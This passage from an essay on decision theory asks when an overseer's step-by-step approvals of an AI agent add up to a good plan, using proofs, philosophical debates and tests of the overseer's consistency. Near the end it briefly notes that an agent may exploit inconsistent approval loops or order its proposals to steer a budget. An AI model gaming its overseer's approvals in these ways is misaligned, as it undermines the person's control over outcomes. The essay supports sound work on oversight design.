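Waiting doesn't help the hitchhiker, because the driver won't take her to town if he expects her to change her mind the next day. So she has a good reason to want an agent that will pay him no matter what she says on arrival. She can limit that commitment to the $100 and keep the right to change her mind about everything else.

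## Conditions under which approved steps add up

The hitchhiker has to commit to a policy in advance because the driver acts on a prediction of what she will do. If nobody is predicting the agent's behavior, and the overseer meets five other conditions, the overseer can rate one step at a time without committing to a policy first. The steps she rates highest will form a plan at least as good as any she could have picked at the start.

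To state this exactly, draw the task as a finite decision tree. At each point, the agent takes a step, a chance event happens with a known probability, or the task ends. A plan names a step for every point where the agent might have to choose. From any point on, a plan leads to a prospect, which is a list of possible endings with their probabilities. An ending includes everything the overseer cares about, such as fees she paid along the way. The agent always takes the top-rated step, or any one of them if several tie. The six conditions are:

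- She can compare any two prospects in the tree (completeness).
- If she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z (transitivity).
- If she finds X at least as good as Y, she finds any gamble with X as a prize at least as good as the same gamble with Y in its place (independence).
- She uses the same ranking at every step.
- She rates each step by the prospect it leads to, given what the agent will do afterward.
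- The endings and probabilities in the tree don't depend on anyone's prediction of the agent's plan.

### The proof

Let $d^*$ be the plan made up of the top-rated steps, and let $g(d,n)$ be the prospect that plan $d$ leads to from point $n$. Write $\succsim$ for "at least as good as". The claim is that

$$g(d^*,n)\succsim g(d,n)\quad\text{for every plan } d \text{ and every point } n.$$

The proof works backward from the endings. At an ending, every plan gives the same result, so the claim is true there.

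At a chance event, suppose the claim already holds at the two points that could come next, $n_1$ and $n_2$, which have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Plan $d$ gives the gamble

$$p\,g(d,n_1)+(1-p)\,g(d,n_2).$$

We first replace $g(d,n_1)$ with $g(d^*,n_1)$. By independence, the resulting gamble is at least as good as the original. We then replace $g(d,n_2)$ with $g(d^*,n_2)$, which again gives a gamble at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the gamble that $d^*$ gives is at least as good as the one that $d$ gives. With more than two branches, we replace them one at a time in the same way.

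At a choice, suppose plan $d$ takes step $a$ to the point $n_a$, while the top-rated step $a^*$ leads to $n_{a^*}$. Then

$$g(d^*,n_{a^*})\succsim g(d^*,n_a)\succsim g(d,n_a).$$

The first comparison holds because the overseer rated $a^*$ at least as high as the other step, and she rated both by what the agent will actually do next, which is to follow $d^*$. The second holds because the claim is already true at $n_a$. The two comparisons combine by transitivity, and repeating this argument back to the start proves that $d^*$ is at least as good as every other plan.

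Each condition rules out a failure from an earlier case.

| Condition dropped | What she can approve | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Setting out and then turning back, which is worse than staying at home | Abraham |
| Transitivity | Paying for swaps that return her to where she started | The professor's contracts |
| Independence | Buying equipment for a risky method, then choosing the safe one | The contract bid |
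| One fixed ranking | Buying a train ticket for a hike, then staying for a film | The present-biased overseer |
| Rating by the actual continuation | Taking a clock apart that the agent can't put back together properly | The clock restorer |
| No dependence on predictions | Keeping the $100, and so never getting the ride | The hitchhiker |

The homeowner could belong in either of two rows. If she always prefers the plain kitchen to the $24,000 one, but also prefers each upgrade to going without it, her preferences aren't transitive. If she stopped preferring the plain kitchen once the work began, her ranking changed. She may also have misjudged what each upgrade was worth, and such small errors can add up over a long task.

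New information, such as news of a coming storm, doesn't count as a change of ranking. The tree should already contain the storm as a chance event. If it doesn't, she has to redraw the tree, and the guarantee covers only the new one.

The tree also has to be finite. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a trader who offers more and more money in an endless series of trades. A person can stop after any trade and keep her gains, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give everything back and pay extra. Stopping one trade later is always better, so no plan is best. An overseer who approves each trade because she expects to stop after the next one will never stop. A deadline solves this by giving her a last step to reason backward from.

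The proof holds even if she refuses to trade some things off against others. Suppose she prefers two candy bars to one, but wouldn't accept any added risk of death, however small, for the second bar. This violates continuity, the remaining basic axiom of expected utility theory, so no ordinary numerical scale of expected value can represent her preferences. Her approvals can still add up, as long as the agent compares options by risk of death first and candy second.

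### Hammond's result

An overseer can often manage with weaker conditions on her ranking in a particular task, but Hammond (2022) shows that she can't in every task. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, he proves that a person can avoid regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle, which extends independence to events with unknown probabilities. Regrettable consequences are prospects she wouldn't choose from all those still open to her. They don't include bad luck or events that her tree left out.

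The professor's contracts show why circular preferences fail Hammond's condition. Hammond requires that she be able to reach whichever contract she would choose from all three, however the dean arranges the choices. Suppose she would choose B. The dean can first offer her C for good and, if she refuses, a choice between A and B. She would take A, so she can't end up with B. In the same way, he can block A by offering B first and then A or C, and block C by offering A first and then B or C, so none of the three contracts meets the condition.

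A similar tree shows why independence matters. With probability $p$, the overseer gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise she gets C. If she prefers A to B, she will take A when the choice comes. If she is not to regret this in advance, she must also prefer the gamble between A and C to the gamble between B and C. Hammond must assume that $p$ is above zero, because allowing zero-probability branches would imply that no consequence is ever regrettable.

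Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows what the sure-thing principle adds. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, because they know how many balls are red. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know 60 balls are black or yellow. Suppose an overseer with these preferences approves the bet on "black or yellow", and then someone draws a ball and tells her it isn't yellow. She is now betting on black but would rather bet on red, so she approves a switch.

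Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested people with a variation of this urn, asking them to choose both before and after a signal. Most people who didn't mind unknown odds kept to their earlier choices and ignored possibilities that the signal had ruled out. Most people who disliked unknown odds failed to do one or both. They were more likely to ignore the ruled-out possibilities than to keep to their earlier choices, so an agent that asked them again after each piece of news would often get a different answer.

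### What McClennen's choosers give up

McClennen, a critic of Hammond's argument, divided its assumptions into four conditions. He argues in *Consequentialist constructions* (McClennen, 1990) that Hammond's single principle, that people should value acts by their consequences, closely parallels these four. Lotito explains which condition each kind of chooser abandons in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The contract overseer, whose preferences violate independence, has to abandon one of the four conditions.

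| McClennen's condition | Who abandons it | What the contract overseer then does |
|---|---|---|
| In a single choice, only the possible results and their probabilities matter | None of the three choosers | |
| She later does what she planned | The naive chooser | Plans on the risky method, then uses the safe one |
| Choosing step by step gives the same plan as choosing all at once | The sophisticated chooser | Rejects her favorite plan because she knows she won't follow it |
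| Her choice depends only on what is still available (separability) | The resolute chooser | Uses the risky method, though she would use the safe one if she had inherited the contract |

Composition is closest to the third of these conditions. The sophisticated chooser always does what she expected to do, so her record looks consistent. But she doesn't get the plan she would have picked from a complete list, and an overseer who checked only whether steps matched predictions would miss this.

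Together, McClennen's conditions imply that preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. He doesn't think this provides much support for those requirements. Someone who finds a violation of independence reasonable can reject one of the conditions instead (*Conclusions*, McClennen, 1990). According to *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (Cubitt, 1996), independence and a consistent ranking also depend on different requirements, so a person could give up one and keep the other.

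The economist Mark Machina proposed a way to keep a plan without satisfying independence. As Lotito describes it, a person continues to count risks she has already faced. The overseer who has won the contract would compare a 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000, as she did before the bid, so she would still prefer the risky method. To rate steps this way, she has to pick the best complete plan first. Otherwise two steps on different branches might each look best given the other, even though changing both would be better.

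### Which conditions reason demands

Philosophers dispute all three conditions on the ranking. Thornley and Broome allow gaps in it, Andreou allows circles, and McClennen allows violations of independence. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rationality requires all three. To defend independence, he imagines someone who prefers A to B but prefers a gamble with B as a prize to the same gamble with A. She holds the gamble with B and knows that, if she wins, a trader will offer her A in exchange. She would accept, so keeping the gamble amounts to having the one with A. She therefore pays at the start to prevent the exchange, just as the contract overseer paid her subcontractor.

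All of these arguments assume separability, so they won't persuade someone who follows McClennen. Bradley and Stefánsson observe in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the same dispute arises over fairness. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticizes Hammond's argument but offers a related one. It also examines Seidenfeld's argument that giving up independence is worse than giving up a complete and transitive ranking. Seidenfeld's argument depends on how a person will later choose between options she finds equally good. Such ties don't undermine the proof above, because independence lets equally good prospects replace each other in a gamble. Without independence, a later tie can affect her choice now.

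An overseer may want to satisfy these conditions even if she could be rational without them, because they let her delegate one step at a time. To satisfy completeness, she only needs a method for comparing the prospects her agent brings her. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which has a method for adding any two numbers but doesn't store every sum.

The other three conditions have a different status. Few people would claim that it is irrational to change one's values. Good forecasting requires rating each step by what will actually follow it, and even a possibilist about obligation can accept that requirement when giving advice. Whether other people act on predictions is a fact about the agent's surroundings, which the overseer may be unable to change.

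### Choosing in batches

An agent with a hundred options may have to show them to its overseer a few at a time. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied when this makes no difference. Let $C(S)$ be the options someone would accept from a set $S$. Choice is path independent if, for any two sets $S$ and $T$,

$$C(S\cup T)=C\big(C(S)\cup C(T)\big).$$

The left side is her choice from everything at once. On the right, she chooses from each set separately and then from the winners.

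Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine fails this test. She picks the $20 bottle from a list priced at $10, $20, $30 and $40. If a waiter first offers her only the two cheaper bottles, she picks the $20 one, and from the other two she picks the $40 one. She then picks the $40 bottle over the $20 one, so a waiter who knows her rule can double her bill by splitting the list.

If she always picks exactly one option, path independence also rules out circular preferences. Whichever option she picks from A, B and C, she must also pick from any smaller set that includes it, because otherwise she could reject it in an early batch. Circular preferences make this impossible, because she would reject each option when it is paired with one of the others.

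Path independence doesn't require a complete ranking if the overseer may accept several options. Suppose she is choosing a hotel and rejects one only if another is both cheaper and closer to the station. She ends up with the same shortlist however the agent divides the list. She still has to pick one hotel from the shortlist, and the rule doesn't determine which.

The condition covers options that stay available on the same terms until the end. It doesn't help the self-torturer, because once she tries a setting, she can never go back to a lower one.

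### Strengths of approval that sum to zero

When an overseer rates how strongly she approves of each change, as the professor did with her swaps, the ratings come from a single scale if and only if they sum to zero around every loop. If they do, we can reconstruct the scale from them.

Suppose an agent is helping someone choose among flats A, B and C. She rates moving from A to B at 3, from B to C at 4, and from C back to A at −7, and she rates each reverse move at the same number with the opposite sign. Her ratings around the loop add up to $3+4-7=0$. If A has a value of 0 and each other flat's value is her rating for moving there from A, then B is worth 3 and C is worth 7. The difference between them is 4, which matches her rating for moving from B to C.

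This works for any ratings $d(X,Y)$ that sum to zero around every loop. Set $v(X)=d(A,X)$. The loop from A to X, from X to Y and back to A gives

$$d(A,X)+d(X,Y)+d(Y,A)=0.$$

Moving from A to Y and back is also a loop, so $d(Y,A)=-d(A,Y)$. Therefore

$$d(X,Y)=d(A,Y)-d(A,X)=v(Y)-v(X).$$

Suppose she rates the move from C to A at −5 instead. The total around the loop is 2, so no single scale fits her ratings, even though she consistently prefers C to B and B to A. An agent that takes the top-rated step goes to C and stays there, but one that adds up its ratings gains 2 points on every lap and keeps moving her around the loop, like the virtual dogs that walked through the garden. So ratings that will be added up have to meet a stricter standard than ratings used only to choose the next step.

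Real ratings contain errors, so loops won't sum to exactly zero. If a typical rating is off by 1 point and the errors are independent, the total for a three-step loop will typically be off by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7 points. One total of 2 is therefore weak evidence against a single scale. A total that stays near 2 when the overseer rates the same loop again is stronger evidence.

### When the overseer only answers yes or no

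Many agents ask only for permission, so the overseer never compares all the possible steps. Suppose she has a fixed, transitive ranking of states and approves a change only if she prefers the result to what she has now. By transitivity, she then prefers the state she ends up in to the one she started from. She can't return to an earlier state, because she would have to prefer that state to itself. If there are finitely many states, the changes eventually stop.

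This is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's, because the result may be far from the best one available. Suppose she lives in a flat worth 6 to her, and the agent finds one worth 7. She approves the move and signs a year's lease. A week later the agent finds a flat worth 10, but the lease prevents her from taking it. She was right to prefer 7 to 6, but she could have done better by estimating what else might come up, which requires her to judge the continuation.

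The guarantee is weaker still when outcomes depend on chance. If she judges gambles by their expected value and approves only those worth more than her present state, she will end up better off on average, but bad luck can still leave her worse off than when she started.

### Properties that every step preserves

An overseer sometimes cares most about keeping one property true. Suppose an agent is reorganizing a family's photo archive that starts with at least two copies of every photo. If the overseer approves only steps that leave at least two copies of every photo, the archive will still have at least two copies of each at the end, because the property holds at the start and no approved step breaks it.

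She doesn't need to rank outcomes or predict later steps for this to work. Different people can check different steps, as long as they all apply the same test. But the guarantee covers only that property, so the archive could still end up with two copies of every photo in folders nobody can make sense of.

The person approving the steps also has to choose a property the agent can keep preserving. If a boat captain's only rule is that the tank must never be empty, each stretch of open sea satisfies the rule until the boat is far from land with a liter left, and then any further stretch would break it. A rule requiring enough fuel to reach a harbor would have made the captain turn back in time.

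Each step can meet the condition "no worse than the last state" while the final state is worse than the first, because the condition compares neighboring states and sets no fixed limit. Take the coffee drinker from *Money-Pump Arguments* who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and suppose she cares only about taste and prefers three lumps to one. If she starts with three, an agent could remove two lumps one at a time, and she would find each cup no worse than the last but like the final cup less than the first. With a fixed, transitive ranking, meeting the condition at every step would also ensure that the final state is no worse than the start. Drift becomes possible when harms too small to notice are counted as no harm.

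### Fixed starting points and budgets

The coffee drinker can stop the drift by comparing every new cup with the first one. She would accept a cup with two lumps, because she can't taste the difference, but refuse a cup with one. The self-torturer could likewise compare each new setting with setting 0. The agent would then never leave her with an outcome she likes less than her starting point.

However, comparing each setting with 0 may let her lose everything she has gained. In the earlier numerical example, the self-torturer's best setting was 225, and by 900 she was no better off than at 0, so this comparison would let the agent advance to 900. She could do better by moving the comparison point up whenever she reaches a setting that is clearly better than it. But she would have to remember what that setting was like, and small gains wouldn't move the point.

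Judging steps against a fixed starting point can also block good plans that look bad halfway through. An agent repairing a slow clock may have to take it apart, and a heap of gears is worse than a slow clock. An overseer who compares the state right after each step with the starting state would therefore never let even a skilled agent repair the clock. She has to compare the starting state with where the step will lead. The starting state may also stop being a sensible standard, for example if the slow clock would have broken down by now anyway.

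With a total budget, the overseer doesn't need to judge the whole result at every step. If the homeowner allows $1,000 for extras, the builder can add two $400 upgrades but not a third. The total spent is easy to check, and each approved step can keep it within the limit.

The drawback of a budget is that the proposals approved first use it up. The homeowner found after a year that only the quiet fan was worth its price. If the builder had proposed it third, she would have already spent the money on deeper drawers and better tiles, and her kitchen would be noisy. An agent that controls the order of proposals therefore controls how she spends the money. She can avoid this by asking for all the proposals before approving any, but some needs only become clear once the work has begun. A budget also doesn't limit anything it leaves out, so a builder with a strict limit on money may take an extra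 month instead.

Total risk also needs a limit. Suppose an overseer approves any step with at most a 1% chance of destroying the photo archive. If each step carries the full 1% risk and the risks are independent, the archive has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 steps. If she instead requires the risks of all the steps to add up to no more than 1%, the chance of losing the archive is at most 1%, however many steps there are and whether or not the risks are independent. She has to estimate the risks honestly, and an agent with a long task may reach the limit before it finishes.

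### Checking an overseer

The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted by Hammond, described a man who is about to pay $2,134.56 for a car. He is inclined to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41, because the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. A developer can test an overseer's judgment similarly by asking about the same change in two situations. Different answers suggest a mistake unless the difference between the situations matters, as it would if the radio were much cheaper to fit at the factory.

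This test might not have helped the homeowner, who would perhaps have paid $400 for better tiles in any kitchen. She needed to see the total. After every five upgrades, say, the builder could show her the original plan, the current one and the bill so far, and ask whether she would have agreed to this on the first day. If she says no, he should stop proposing upgrades until she has worked out which of her answers she stands by.

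To test for circular or uneven preferences, the developer can repeat some questions to measure how often the approver slips, ask how strongly she approves of each step in a few loops of changes that return to the starting option, and show her the same options in different batches. With ten options, 36 three-step loops pass through one chosen option. If the ratings in each of these loops sum to zero, and reversing a change always reverses the sign of its rating, then the ratings in every other loop also sum to zero.

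Another test is to have her approve a plan that depends on a chance event, then ask her again after the event. Anything she learns in between must be something the plan already allowed for, since other news could be a good reason to change her mind. She can also write down what she expects the agent to do next each time she rates a step. If the agent often does something else, she is rating steps on a wrong assumption about what follows, even if her preferences are consistent. Before the agent deals with suppliers or negotiators, she should ask whether any of them will act on a prediction of its behavior, because she may then need to approve a policy in advance.

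An overseer can pass these tests on a sample and still be inconsistent. If 100 randomly chosen loops reveal no problem, as many as 3% of all loops could still be bad, at 95% confidence. An agent that searches for steps she will approve may find those loops and repeat them. The developer should also let the agent search for such loops in a simulation and show the overseer what it finds before giving it real money to spend.
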